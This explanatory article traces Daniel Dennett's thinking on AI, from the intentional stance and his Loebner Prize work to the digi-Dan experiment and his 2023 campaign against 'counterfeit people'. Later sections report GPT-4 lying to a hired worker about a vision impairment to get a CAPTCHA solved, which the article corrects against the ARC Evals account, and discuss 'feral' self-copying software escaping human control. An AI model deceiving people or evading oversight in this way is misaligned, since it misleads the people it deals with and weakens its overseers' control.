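# Daniel Dennett on AI in his last year: I've Been Thinking and the interviews of 2023–24

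## What had Dennett said about AI before 2023?

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher of mind who taught at Tufts University and wrote popular books on consciousness, evolution, free will and religion. In the last year of his life, he warned that AI systems that pass for human, which he called "counterfeit people", could destroy the trust that civilisation depends on. He made this argument in a magazine essay in spring 2023, published his memoir *I've Been Thinking* later that year, and continued to discuss the subject in interviews until his death on 19 April 2024.

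By 2023, Dennett had been writing about AI for decades. In an early essay, *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that "AI is, in large measure, philosophy," because both are concerned with how a physical thing can get knowledge of the world and use it to act well. He had studied at Oxford in the 1960s under Gilbert Ryle, a fierce critic of Descartes, and he told Prospect in 2017 that the picture of the mind as "a sort of little god inside the head" was a dead end. A miraculous thing can do anything, so it explains nothing. He thought minds consist of mindless parts. No single neuron understands anything, but enough of them, organised in the right way, make up a person who does. He summarised this as "We're robots made of robots made of robots" in a New York debate, quoted in *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019).

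If that is right, nothing in principle rules out a mind made of other materials. The philosopher John Searle disagreed. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols so well that people outside take him for a speaker. Searle concluded that running a program can never amount to understanding. Dennett argued for years that Searle was wrong to look for the understanding in the man, who is only one part of the system. By 2019 he was tired of the subject, and told Brockman's audience that the Chinese Room was "a defective thought experiment" and that he didn't want to talk about it.

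### Two ideas behind the warnings

Dennett's best-known tool was the intentional stance, which Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, traces to a 1971 article. To take the stance is to predict what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A physicist could in principle predict a chess program's next move from the voltages in the computer, but nobody could finish the calculation in time. A programmer could work through the code line by line, which is easier but still slow. An ordinary player who knows nothing about the machinery can suppose that the program wants to win, knows the rules and sees the board, and then ask what a sensible opponent would do. If a pawn attacks its queen, the program will almost certainly move the queen unless it has a better move. Dennett held that a system whose behaviour people can reliably predict in this way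 has beliefs and desires, and that there is no further hidden fact about whether it *really* has them.

Competence without comprehension is Dennett's phrase for doing something well without understanding what one is doing or why. Natural selection is the main example. In June 2019 he explained the idea to Shevlin, in *Interview with Daniel Dennett*, using the example of the cuckoo. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest. There is a good reason for this, since the chick then gets all the food its foster parents bring, but neither the chick nor anything else involved knows the reason. Chicks that happened to push eggs out ate better and left more descendants, so the habit spread over many generations.

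Dennett credited Alan Turing with the same discovery in another field: a mechanical device can solve any problem precise enough to compute, without a trace of insight, as WNYC's *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?* describes it. On this account, comprehension arrives late. Dennett told Shevlin that it is "the product of multiple layers of competence." He saw nothing magical about comprehension, but he didn't attribute it freely. In Big Think's *AI is evolving on its own. Does that make it dangerous?*, a video from about 2017, he said that Google Translate "doesn't know what it's talking about" when it turns Turkish into English, and doesn't have to.

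### 2015: the singularity as urban legend

The literary agent John Brockman used to put one question a year to scientists and writers on his website, Edge. In 2015 he asked what they thought about machines that think. Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity*, replied that the singularity, the supposed point at which machines improve themselves beyond human intelligence and control, had "the earmarks of an urban legend". He said it combined a certain scientific plausibility with a punch line that makes people shudder. He granted that it might be possible in principle, but objected that the alarm, which Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had helped to spread, drew attention away from a problem that could arrive without further breakthroughs.

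That problem was the surrender of control to machines that cannot think. Dennett wrote that people had spent centuries learning enough about nature to direct their own affairs, and now they were about to put civilisation "on auto-pilot". His last sentence described the danger as "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence."

Dennett thought the process was hard to resist because each step makes sense on its own. It would be foolish to do long sums on paper with a calculator at hand, and a phone tracks its owner's location better than the owner does. Medicine is a later step in the same process. If a system like IBM's Watson, which had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, turned out to diagnose better than human experts, doctors would have a moral duty to use it, whether or not it really thinks. A doctor who overruled it would risk a malpractice suit.

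Dennett saw nothing wrong with handing drudgery to machines so long as people didn't delude themselves about the machines or let their own skills waste away. He was not confident about either, though he proposed no new law. He cited ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's very simple early chatbot, as proof that people always credit such programs with too much understanding. He also thought people had already become so dependent on technology that an internet crash could set off a panic capable of destroying society in a few days.

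### 2017: "should go to jail"

He did propose one two years later. *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, his book on the evolution of minds, came out early in 2017, and Tufts University lists its last chapter as "The Age of Post-Intelligent Design". Maden (2024), in *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?*, quotes the main passages on AI. Dennett was "not worried about humanity creating a race of super-intelligent agents". He thought such agents were possible in principle, but that building them was a task "orders of magnitude larger and more difficult" than enthusiasts had claimed. He considered other, less dramatic scenarios much more likely and close at hand.

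The main danger is the one he described in 2015, in nearly the same words, but now his theory helps explain it. People will "over-estimate the comprehension of our latest thinking tools" and so give them authority too early. Schools teach people to understand things so that they can do them, and Shevlin later heard him say that this leads us to treat comprehension as "the source and guarantor of our competence". So when a machine performs brilliantly, people think it understands, and they start trusting it with jobs it does poorly.

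His remedies in the chapter concerned how AI systems are presented. He wanted people to "expose and ridicule all gratuitous anthropomorphism", such as increasingly human voices and canned jokes, and he thought people should know when they are dealing with a computer. Advertisers would have to disclose every known shortcoming of their software, much as drug companies list side effects. He wrote that systems that deliberately hide their gaps are fraudulent, and Maden quotes him as saying that their creators "should go to jail", and that making or using an AI that "impersonates a human being" should be a crime. This statement matters most for dating his later warning.

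In 2017, about six years before his *Atlantic* essay on counterfeit people, Dennett called in print for criminal penalties for those who make or use AI that impersonates people. In the passages that Maden gives, Dennett's reasoning is narrower than this demand. He is concerned with harm to people who rely on a machine that is less able than it looks, and he treats the human manner as an offence because it helps to conceal the incompetence.

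Dennett said much the same in interviews about the book. In *Minds, Machines and Evolution* (2017), from the American radio programme Living on Earth, the host, Steve Curwood, asked him about machines coming to rule over people. According to WNYC, Dennett accepted that there was a real risk of takeover but said people had misunderstood it. He said they would come to depend too much on machines, even if the machines never became autonomous. If the power grid failed, he said, everyone would be back in the nineteenth century.

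Dennett didn't want machines to become autonomous. In a Big Think video, he described the common view that the way to make AI more intelligent is to make it more human as "a very dubious assumption". He argued that engineers should leave out ulterior motives and a drive to exist or compete, because these aren't crucial to what the systems do well. "We're much better off with tools than with colleagues," he said. The owner of a tool can switch it off or take it apart like a car. He thought a conscious robot was possible but would require a revolution in computer design, right down to the hardware, and would bring little benefit and some serious dangers.

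Dennett also spoke about trust in 2017, when he told Prospect that truth and shared factual knowledge were "more fragile than we ever thought", in ways he hadn't imagined. He was talking about Donald Trump and the new respectability of science denial. The remark suggests that he was thinking about the fragility of common knowledge that year, but not that he had yet connected it with machines.

### 2019: "What Can We Do?"

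The connection appears two years later in Dennett's essay for *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection of 25 pieces on AI that Brockman edited. The essay went back to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, and his 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Wiener had feared that some people would use machines, "helpless by themselves", to control the rest. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (2019), the adaptation that *WIRED* ran on 19 February, Dennett said those dangers had become pervasive. AI could now produce almost undetectable forgeries of recordings, which might end "the brief Age of Photographic Evidence". He added that destroying a reputation for credibility takes far fewer resources than protecting one.

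His answer to the title's question started from Wiener's word "helpless". He argued that current systems are helpless because they are not agents, rather than because they are shackled agents. They are not agents because nobody can move them by giving them reasons. They depend on human intelligence, extracting patterns from whatever people have produced, including bad habits. He said "We're making tools, not colleagues", and thought the great danger was failing to see the difference, which law and politics should therefore defend. He considered general AI "possible in principle but not desirable", and thought the chief risk of limited AI was that people would mistake it for general AI.

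Dennett put some of the blame on Turing. A machine passes the Turing test if judges who converse with it take it for a human being, and designers had been adding "cutesy humanoid touches" to their products ever since. He called these touches false advertising. His legal proposals were more detailed than in 2017. Anyone who encourages more trust in a system than it deserves should be held morally and legally responsible. Operators would need a licence and a bond, as pharmacists and crane operators do. To earn the licence, they would take a reversed Turing test, which would assess the judge's ability to find the system's weak spots. He admitted that this would train people to look at an apparent person and refuse to treat it as one, which he called "an ugly talent, reeking of racism or species-ism".

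The essay is milder than the book on punishment. Dennett asked for "heavy penalties" for manufacturers who "overlook" flaws in their products, but the *WIRED* version contains no prison term and no crime of impersonation.

It does contain a new argument against artificial colleagues. Dennett had once challenged the students in a Tufts seminar to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. Understanding the clauses is easier than making a credible promise, which requires that the promiser stand to lose something by breaking it. A robot, like Superman, is too invulnerable to lose much. Prison barely inconveniences a robot with no wanderlust, and dismantling it does not kill it if someone has kept a copy of the software.

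### 2019: the debate with Chalmers

On 9 March 2019, more than 1,200 people came to Pioneer Works in Brooklyn to hear Dennett debate superintelligence with David Chalmers, the New York University philosopher known for the "hard problem" of consciousness. Brockman moderated. Chalmers argued that superintelligence was possible and gave the standard account of how it could arise. Once an AI matches people at designing AI, a slightly later model will be better at it than people. That model can then design something better than any human could, and its successors can do the same. He didn't expect this within twenty years, or even fifty.

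Dennett said he disagreed with almost none of it, but would put the emphasis elsewhere. He compared conscious AI to a bridge across the Atlantic, which is possible but will never be built. "We're not going to see it", he said, partly because the world already has plenty of conscious agents and the artificial ones would be worse. He thought that long before superintelligence, people would depend so much on lesser machines that they would become "fragile and brittle", and he asked whether anyone in the room could still extract a square root by hand. He also disliked that the market for elderly care would reward machines that pose as companions. After watching people warm to the MIT robot Cog, he expected the hard part to be convincing the public that such machines were *not* conscious.

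Chalmers found the vision of AI as a mere adviser beautiful but doubted it was realistic. He pointed out that navigation software began by suggesting a route for the driver to follow, and then Tesla added a button that let the car follow the route itself. In finance and war, where speed decides the outcome, he thought the pressure to take the human out of the loop would be far stronger. This is probably the most serious objection anyone put to Dennett's position in these years, and Dennett had no real answer to it. He told Brockman's audience that if Chalmers was right that autonomous AI was inevitable, "then we're in for a very bad future indeed". He said that engineers who tried to install goals from the top down would get something brittle, and that if they let systems evolve from the bottom up, "we will not be in control."

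Dennett was "not deathly afraid right now" because he thought those who expected conscious, intelligent AI soon were "just wrong". He estimated that Watson was a fraction of one percent of such an AI. In June he told Shevlin that even getting Watson to hold a conversation would take another thousand person-centuries of brilliant work, but within four years anyone with a browser could have a long conversation with ChatGPT.

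Dennett told Shevlin that the success of deep learning had left him "pretty much gobsmacked", because he knew the earlier neural networks and their limits. That gave him some warning that his forecasts might be wrong. He still saw the new systems as material from which someone might one day build an agent, and he thought nobody should. He wanted to prevent artificial general intelligence, and said he had some early ideas about the political and legal work that would take.

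## What does I've Been Thinking say about AI?

*I've Been Thinking* is an intellectual memoir in which AI is one subject among many. Skeptic magazine's description of the book lists AI last among its themes, after language, evolution, logic and religion. Dennett describes how he came to his ideas, whom he argued with, and what he did away from philosophy, including farming, sailing and making cider. In the prologue he offers to explain "how I became such a good thinker" and to pass on his methods. W. W. Norton published the book in the United States and Allen Lane in Britain in autumn 2023, when Dennett was 81.

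Most of what *I've Been Thinking* says about AI is history. Chapter 24 is about the Turing test, chapter 25 about robots, and chapter 26 about the AI pioneers Seymour Papert and Marvin Minsky. The last chapter, 36, is titled "What If I'm Wrong?". Penguin's authorised extract covers only the prologue and the start of chapter 1, so the evidence for the later chapters comes from reviews, readers' quotations, and Dennett's own papers and interviews.

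### The Turing test and the Loebner Prize

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he found too vague to answer. In it, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. *Turing's Brainchild*, an essay from the Santa Fe Institute's press, compares the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which turns a delicate judgement about whether the ball went in into a result nobody can dispute.

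Dennett had defended the test for decades, arguing that it is much harder than it looks. A conversation can turn to any subject, so a machine that could keep one up with a determined judge would need many abilities that people use without noticing. A review of his 1998 collection *Brainchildren* on the site stevereads (2010) lists some of them, such as long experience of living in the world, a sense of humour, and a grasp of why someone is asking. Dennett said at the outset that no program was close to passing.

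In 1991 the businessman Hugh Loebner began paying for an annual contest based on the Turing test. Judges typed to hidden people and programs, then ranked them by how human they seemed. The best program won a small prize each year, and Loebner reserved a much larger one for a program that could pass the test. Dennett chaired the committee that ran the first contests. To give the programs a chance, the organisers let each one stick to a single topic. The first winner's topic was "whimsical conversation", in which a nonsensical reply would not reveal that it came from a program.

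So the contest rewarded tricks for fooling judges rather than intelligence. The memoir also cites Goodhart's law, which fits this case well, though the line may come from another chapter: "whenever a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The quotation appears on a page of quotations that kirk.is put online in 2024.

### Cog

Dennett's interest in robots went back to a 1978 commentary, *Why Not the Whole Iguana?*. AI researchers were then modelling small pieces of human ability, such as chess, and he suggested that they model a whole simpler creature instead. In 1993 an MIT team under the roboticist Rodney Brooks set out to build something more ambitious, a humanoid robot called Cog, and Dennett joined them.

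Dennett thought the Cog project would improve the debate about conscious robots, in which philosophers had considered only what is possible in principle. In *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot*, he called this a "factually impoverished arena". Cog was supposed to speak, handle objects using its own eyes as a guide, and protect itself from harm. In a passage that Edwards (2000) quoted in an online discussion of the paper, Dennett wrote that nobody was likely ever to make a robot conscious "in just the way we human beings are." But in *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds*, Dennett (1994) allowed that robots might some day be conscious, since people are "a sort of robot" too.

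Dennett also found an early case of what he later called competence without comprehension. At a workshop, the roboticist Maja Mataric showed a video of her robots moving around the laboratory and remarked that they were flocking, "but that's not what they think they're doing." In *Cog as a Thought Experiment*, Dennett (1995) took this as a vivid example of machines doing something clever without representing, or needing to represent, what they were doing.

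Cog never did most of what the team had planned. Bryson, who worked on the robot from 1993 to 1995, wrote in *the attentional spotlight* that it was slightly embarrassing to write about Dennett and Cog, because the project never came close to testing Dennett's ideas as the team had hoped. But the little that worked had a surprising effect on people. When Cog heard a sound, its eyes jumped towards it, and then its head turned to bring the eyes back to the middle of their range. The system did very little else, but Brooks reported in *A Talk by Rodney Brooks* that people found it "eerily human".

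Dennett draws on this reaction in the memoir. The lesson he takes from Cog, in a passage quoted on kirk.is, is "Don't trust your 'intuitions'!" People's convictions about what is alive or conscious are easy to provoke and manipulate. He asks the reader to imagine opening an oyster and finding a smiley face with two eyespots and long, blinking lashes. Few people would eat it. He adds that if apples had chubby faces with dimples, "they would disconcert even the vegans."

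A face would not give the oyster a richer inner life, and an oyster that did suffer would get no sympathy without a face. Dennett's worry, as in his 2019 debate with Chalmers, was that people would infer a richer inner life from a face. The Cog passage is the closest thing in the memoir's known text to his later warning about counterfeit people, although it concerns a 1990s robot that could barely do anything.

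The chapter on Minsky and Papert seems gentler. Minsky helped found MIT's AI laboratory, and Papert, his colleague there, helped create Logo, a programming language for children. O'Grady (2024), reviewing the memoir for *Philosophy Now*, says that Dennett had a long feud with Searle but friendly arguments and collaborations with Minsky and Papert. In the one story about Minsky on kirk.is, he looked through the ragtime scores on the piano and said, "I see you like music that's *obvious*." Dennett thought this rather rude but conceded that ragtime often is obvious, and said that was part of its charm.

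### The digi-Dan experiment

In 2022 Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, worked with Anna Strasser and Matthew Crosby to make a version of GPT-3 that would write like Dennett. They called it digi-Dan. GPT-3 was a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue text, and OpenAI had released it two years before ChatGPT. *Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) gives the details.

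Dennett sent them everything of his that existed in digital form. They converted 15 books and 269 articles into plain text, about three million tokens (short runs of characters that average three-quarters of a word). On 11 March 2022 they gave GPT-3 extra training on this text. They then wrote ten questions on subjects such as consciousness, God and the self, and Dennett answered each one sincerely in a short paragraph. The team put the same questions to the model as an interview and kept four of its answers to each.

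The researchers did not select the model's answers for quality. They discarded answers that were too short, one that described Dennett in the third person, and one that might have caused offence. They cut the rest to about the length of Dennett's own answers and edited the punctuation so that the dashes wouldn't show which answer was his.

Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work, most of whom had read more than a thousand pages of it, then saw each question with five answers in random order and had to say which one was his. They were right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing and the 80% or more that the team had expected. Readers of Schwitzgebel's blog, many with doctorates in philosophy, were right 48% of the time. Ordinary participants, who were asked only to pick out the answer by the "actual human philosopher", averaged 1.2 correct out of five, which was not reliably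 better than chance.

Some of the experts' success came from Dennett's use of first names. They did best on the questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, whom Dennett called "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model mostly used surnames.

On two questions, more experts chose one of the machine's answers than chose Dennett's. When asked about free will, Dennett replied that anyone who can ask for reasons, and consider whether they are persuasive, already shows the kind of freedom worth having. Eight experts recognised this answer as his, but eleven chose a duller machine answer that began by distinguishing types of freedom, such as not being physically constrained. That is a standard opening for philosophers who, like Dennett, think free will can exist even if physical causes determine everything people do.

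The other question was whether anyone could build a robot with beliefs, and whether a chess machine's beliefs are a convenient fiction. Dennett wrote that today's smart machines have no beliefs, "thank goodness", because they aren't autonomous agents and can't act on beliefs. He wrote that the best way to make a robot with beliefs was still to "have a baby". Only five experts chose his answer. Eleven chose a machine-generated answer according to which some robots, such as Brooks's at MIT, already have beliefs and desires.

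The experts' mistake was understandable. In *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025), Schwitzgebel points out that the Dennett of the 1970s and 1980s was famous for holding that a chess machine has beliefs. Schwitzgebel says Dennett had become much more sceptical about AI by the end of his career, but his writing from that period was only a small part of what went into the model. Dennett thought he had been too brief. On 22 July 2022 he told the team that he wished he had added a sentence, because he still insisted that chess computers are "very limited" agents whose behaviour people can predict from the intentional stance.

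Schwitzgebel's team checked whether the model was copying. In *GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words* (2022), Schwitzgebel reports that a plagiarism checker found only 5% similarity between the answers and existing text, and marked none of the answers as similar to Dennett's works. The team also searched for runs of six or more words that appeared in both the answers and the training material. They found 21, all of them book titles or stock phrases like "of course it begs the question".

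The result is easy to overstate, though, because the experts read single paragraphs and could not ask follow-up questions. Schwitzgebel and colleagues say it was not a Turing test. The team assumed that the experts would have reliably identified the model in a proper conversation, partly because it could take in only about 2,000 tokens at a time and would soon have lost track.

The experts also had to pick Dennett's answer from a set that included four by the machine, so an expert who correctly dismissed three of the machine's answers but chose the fourth scored nothing on that question. When the experts instead rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how much it sounded like Dennett, his own averaged 3.73 and the machine's 2.34. Some of the machine's answers were hopeless, including one that compared treating an animal well to treating a stone well, which averaged 1.20. The experiment does not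 show that digi-Dan had opinions about anything, and the team thought it very unlikely that it did.

### Did digi-Dan prompt the alarm?

In *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, an essay on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher of law John Danaher writes that it isn't clear what set off Dennett's concern, but based on Dennett's memoir, he thinks part of it may have come from the digi-Dan project. Danaher's comment is the best evidence that Dennett discusses the experiment in the book, since none of the main reviews and interviews about the book mentions digi-Dan.

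Schwitzgebel posted the first results on his blog, The Splintered Mind, on 25 July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and ten months before Dennett's essay in *The Atlantic*. Schwitzgebel and colleagues warn that presenting machine text as a real person's views would arguably be counterfeiting, and they credit the idea partly to an interview Dennett gave *The Economist* in 2022.

But that interview was for a podcast episode on whether AI could become sentient. In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine had made international news by saying that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, already was. Dennett is at least as likely to have been thinking of that claim.

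Dennett's own explanations of his alarm don't point to digi-Dan either. In Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett's Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI*, from October 2023, he talked about software that copies itself and mutates, and about a report that GPT-4 had tricked a person into solving a test meant to keep bots out. He didn't mention the model of himself. He had cooperated with that project throughout. He liked tools, and he seems to have seen digi-Dan as one, since he suggested to the team that a composer or an artist might use a similar program to generate many drafts, pick the best and edit them.

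Danaher presents his suggestion only as a possibility. The strongest evidence against it is that in 2017, five years before anyone trained digi-Dan, Dennett had already called for prison for the makers of AI that impersonates people. The experiment can't have given him the idea, but it may have convinced him that the problem had arrived, since he had now seen people who knew his work well mistake a machine's paragraphs for his.

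### When he wrote it, and what he took back

Dennett's memoir came out five months after his *Atlantic* essay, but he wrote at least part of it earlier. In the prologue he describes the heart surgery he had in October 2006 and counts what he has published in "the sixteen years since that operation", so he wrote that sentence in late 2022 or the first nine months of 2023. His friend Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist, recalls in a foreword to the 2025 paperback that he read the manuscript some months before publication. The biologist Jerry Coyne had finished the book by 27 August 2023, when he wrote about it on his site Why Evolution Is True.

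Dennett probably completed most of the text before the *Atlantic* essay appeared in May 2023. It is much harder to tell whether he finished before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, because he went through several drafts, cutting hundreds of pages, and the date of one sentence in the prologue doesn't show when he wrote the rest. Tufts Now reports that after retiring in 2022 he "wrote his memoir and began issuing warnings", as if these were separate activities, and it bases its account of the warnings on the essay and the interview rather than the book.

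The book's reception also suggests that AI is a minor subject in it. Julian Baggini, who reviewed the memoir and interviewed Dennett for *Prospect* in October 2023, treated it as a model of how to live a philosophical life and complained about some of the anecdotes, but didn't raise the dangers of AI. In a long interview published by *The Freethinker* that December, AI comes up only indirectly, when Dennett says that machines "can be a little bit conscious". Other journalists who interviewed Dennett wanted to talk about AI, while reviewers wrote about other things. In Tufts University's list of the coverage, at least five of the interviews have AI in their titles, but none of the seven reviews does. Coyne complained that the *New York Times* had asked too many questions about AI and that the topic bored him to tears.

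*A Welcome Diversion Around Dennett*, psybertron's reader's account of the whole memoir, mentions no change of view on AI in its description of the last chapter, the natural place to look for a retraction. It describes the chapter as being about the value of documenting errors, Dennett's own and other people's. Dennett had been fond of the chapter's title question, "What if I'm wrong?", for years. In the essay he wrote after his surgery, which he reprints in the prologue, he praised medicine for its habit of asking that question and recommended the habit to religious believers.

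No other reviewer reports one either, and there are signs that he stood by what he had said. In the prologue he still lists Searle among the philosophers whose "brilliant mistakes" he had spent his career correcting. According to psybertron, he also confirms in the memoir that he regarded *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* as his masterpiece and the best summary of his life's work. The final chapter of that book contains the demand for prison.

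## What did Dennett mean by "counterfeit people", and what did he want done?

Dennett brought the phrase "counterfeit people" to a wide public with his essay *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, which The Atlantic published online on 16 May 2023. The essay takes only about 1,200 words to argue for penalties as severe as life imprisonment, and Dennett spent the next eleven months expanding on the argument in interviews.

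### The argument in The Atlantic

Dennett compared counterfeit people to counterfeit money. He wrote that societies have treated counterfeiting as a very serious crime for as long as money has existed, because it undermines the trust they depend on. A shopkeeper accepts a banknote without examining it because nearly all banknotes are genuine. If enough were fake, nobody could safely accept the genuine ones either. Dennett thought people online were in much the same position as the shopkeeper. They assume that whoever answers them is a real person, and AI had now made it possible "for anybody to make counterfeit people" convincing enough to pass.

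Dennett argued that counterfeit people work because of the intentional stance, in which people naturally treat anything that seems to talk sensibly as a person. He thought this habit was "almost impossible to resist, even for experts". A machine that people treat as a person can, like a persuasive person, distract them, play on their fears and win them over on behalf of whoever runs it. Although Dennett wrote that anybody could make a fake, he was thinking mainly of the most powerful people, corporations and governments. The fakes would talk people into views that made them easier to manipulate the next time. Democracy, he wrote, depends on the "informed (not misinformed) consent of the governed", so voters who got their opinions this way would no longer be governing themselves.

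He also described a harm that doesn't require anyone to be fooled. Even if people had reliable ways to expose fakes, they would have to use them, and Dennett asked readers how they would feel if their friends and family tried "gotcha questions" on them in every online conversation. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* remarked that he mentioned the effects on personal life only briefly. That's a pity, because this is probably the stronger half of his argument, since it requires only that fakes be good enough to make people suspicious, not that they change minds on a large scale, as the political half does.

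Dennett told the BBC in December 2023 that counterfeit people would lead to paranoia or apathy. He had already described both in the essay. The gotcha questions are an example of the paranoia. He also predicted the apathy, writing that people who can't tell what is real will stop paying attention and become "passive and ignorant pawns".

In his October 2023 interview with Tufts Now, Dennett returned to his 2019 worry about forged recordings and extended it to testimony. Most of what anyone knows comes from other people, such as witnesses, reporters and doctors, and he feared that AI would destroy civilisation "by destroying testimony and evidence". If a machine could have produced any given eyewitness account, genuine accounts lose their value too. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's safety document for that model, similarly warns that widespread doubt helps those who profit from distrust,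 an effect that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the liar's dividend. For example, a politician caught on a real recording can dismiss it as a fake.

By his last months, Dennett was using himself as the example. In *Daniel Dennett's last interview*, conducted over Zoom and published by The Spectator eight days after his death in 2024, he pointed out to the interviewer that "you're talking to a fake Dennett" was now a practical possibility. He used the term "counterfeit people" both for fakes of real people and for invented strangers who argue about politics online. A fake Dennett exploits the trust a listener already has in him, whereas an invented stranger has to earn that trust in conversation.

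### "Feral" software

Dennett thought that counterfeit people, unlike nuclear bombs, could reproduce, and he called this the feature that made losing control of them a real possibility. Evolution by natural selection requires things that get copied, with small differences that affect which copies get copied again. Those things don't have to be alive. Richard Dawkins had made this point in 1976 in *The Selfish Gene*, where he introduced memes, units of culture that spread by being copied.

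Software fits the pattern well because programs are easy to copy and people constantly alter the copies. If people use and pass on the versions that hold their attention, programs will get better at holding it, even if nobody sets out to build a manipulative one. Dennett wrote that counterfeit people were "already beginning to manipulate us into midwiving their progeny". In an interview recorded a few weeks before his death for Brian Keating's podcast *Into the Impossible*, he said the process needed only "a few slips by second rate engineers", not bad actors. He thought biologists were well ahead of AI researchers at containing such risks, because they had worked for years under graded safety rules meant to stop modified organisms from escaping.

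In Tufts Now, Dennett used terms for animals to describe software. Darwin had seen that the key to domestication is control over reproduction. Farmers decide which cows breed, but nobody controls the breeding of rats or pigeons. Biologists call such species synanthropic, because they have evolved to live very well around people. Feral animals, like feral pigs, descend from domesticated ones but have escaped control, and they "don't have our interests at heart at all". Dennett said that "feral synanthropic software has arrived". He credited his friend Susan Blackmore, who wrote *The Meme Machine*, with the idea that programs might come to copy such material from one another, with no human mind involved.

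Part of his evidence that this was already happening was a story about GPT-4, which he told to Tufts Now. He said the model had apparently realised it was being tested, evaded control, gone onto the web and lied to a person to get a CAPTCHA solved (a puzzle websites use to keep bots out), which gave it access to software its makers wanted to keep from it. OpenAI and *The TaskRabbit example*, a fuller account by the testers at ARC Evals, report that GPT-4 did tell a hired worker it had a vision impairment. But they also report that the testers had given it the task of hiring someone, that a researcher carried out its clicks and gave it a hint when it got stuck, and that the CAPTCHA had timed out by the time it submitted the answer.

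The same tests also weaken the case for the word "feral". ARC Evals found that the versions of GPT-4 it tried were ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources. Dennett's argument doesn't strictly need programs that copy themselves, since wheat has spread over much of the world because people plant it. But wheat is domesticated, and in 2023 a model like GPT-4 was closer to wheat than to a feral pig, because one company decided where it ran and could withdraw it. "Feral" better describes models that anyone can download, since nobody can recall the copies.

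### Extinction without a takeover

On 30 May 2023, two weeks after the essay, the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dennett signed it, along with many AI researchers who were worried about machines taking over.

In July, Dennett told the actor Alan Alda, in a podcast that Tufts University lists as "Fake People Aren't Funny", that the danger came from "quite stupid" systems that fool people. He was not worried in the same way about machines that can outthink humans. When The Spectator's interviewer raised that threat, he described the scenario in which a conscious superintelligence takes over the world and enslaves everyone, and added, "Yawn!"

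A person could sign the statement while thinking that the machines would do their damage without wanting anything, because it specifies an outcome but no cause. Its comparisons to nuclear war and pandemics also suited Dennett, who had just written in The Atlantic that counterfeit people were weapons worse than nuclear bombs in one respect, and that "another pandemic is coming". He thought highly autonomous AI would be dangerous and wanted people not to build it.

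But Dennett argued that lost trust could end civilisation, which is not the same as killing everyone, and neither the essay nor these interviews explain how one would lead to the other. By June 2023 he had also lent his name to the warning about extinction. Schliesser observed that month that Dennett's warning about counterfeit people had barely changed the public discussion, because it had to compete with talk of extinction, which Schliesser considered much more far-fetched but scarier and better funded.

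### What he wanted done

Dennett wanted the law to forbid both making and "passing along" counterfeit people, just as it forbids both printing fake money and spending it. He had called for prison in 2017, but he now went much further. He opposed capital punishment for any crime, but wrote that it would be "reassuring to know" that executives and their technicians risked life in prison, as well as billions in restitution.

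He also wanted AI companies, naming Google and OpenAI, to be liable for any misuse of their products and of "the products of their products". Liability would be strict, so a victim would not have to prove negligence or bad intent. This may be the most practical part of the plan, because it involves insurers. A company that had to pay for every deception carried out with its software would have good reason to make the software easy to recognise, and its insurer would insist on it.

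Dennett took the technical part of his proposal from banknotes. Many currencies' notes carry the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings that scanners and copiers can recognise. Dennett told Keating that a high-end colour copier won't copy euros. He proposed that AI companies put a nearly indelible watermark in whatever their systems produce, and that phones, computers and televisions carry software that detects the mark and interrupts with a warning. In the essay he hoped manufacturers would cooperate, but he told Keating he wanted the law to require detection in anything that connects to the internet.

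He didn't expect this to be foolproof. Almost nobody examines a twenty-dollar bill, he said, because good technology and the threat of ten years in jail make forging one more trouble than it's worth. He wanted to make counterfeit people equally unprofitable.

The comparison with banknotes has a serious weakness, because the pattern on a banknote marks the genuine article, while Dennett's watermark would mark the fake. A forger of banknotes has to reproduce the security features and get past the machines that detect the pattern. A forger of people only has to leave the watermark out or remove it. Dennett saw part of this, and told Keating that it should be "particularly against the law" to introduce a counterfeit person without the watermark, since nobody would do that by accident. Such a law would help prosecute someone who had already been caught, but it wouldn't protect the person in the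 conversation, whose phone would detect no watermark and give no warning, and who may be more trusting as a result.

### What counts as a counterfeit person?

Crispin Sartwell, then a philosophy professor, complained that Dennett never defined what he wanted to ban. Sartwell teased him about this on Twitter in the weeks after the essay came out, and recounted it after Dennett's death in *I Am the Most Dangerous Artifact in Human History* (2024), on the site Splice Today. He asked whether the ban would cover Siri, his Roomba, video game characters or his cat. He also joked that the novelist Martin Amis was relieved to have died before anyone could prosecute him for creating counterfeit persons.

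Dennett replied in two emails, neither of which contained a definition. On 26 May 2023 he accused Sartwell of misrepresenting him to get attention and told him he looked "silly and needy". Sartwell posted the email. On 1 June Dennett objected to this and added, "I always try hard to make myself understood; sometimes I fail."

It's odd that Dennett didn't give the easy answer to most of Sartwell's examples. Play money isn't counterfeit, because nobody is trying to pass it off as real. By the same test, a character in a novel isn't a counterfeit person, and neither is a chatbot clearly labelled as one.

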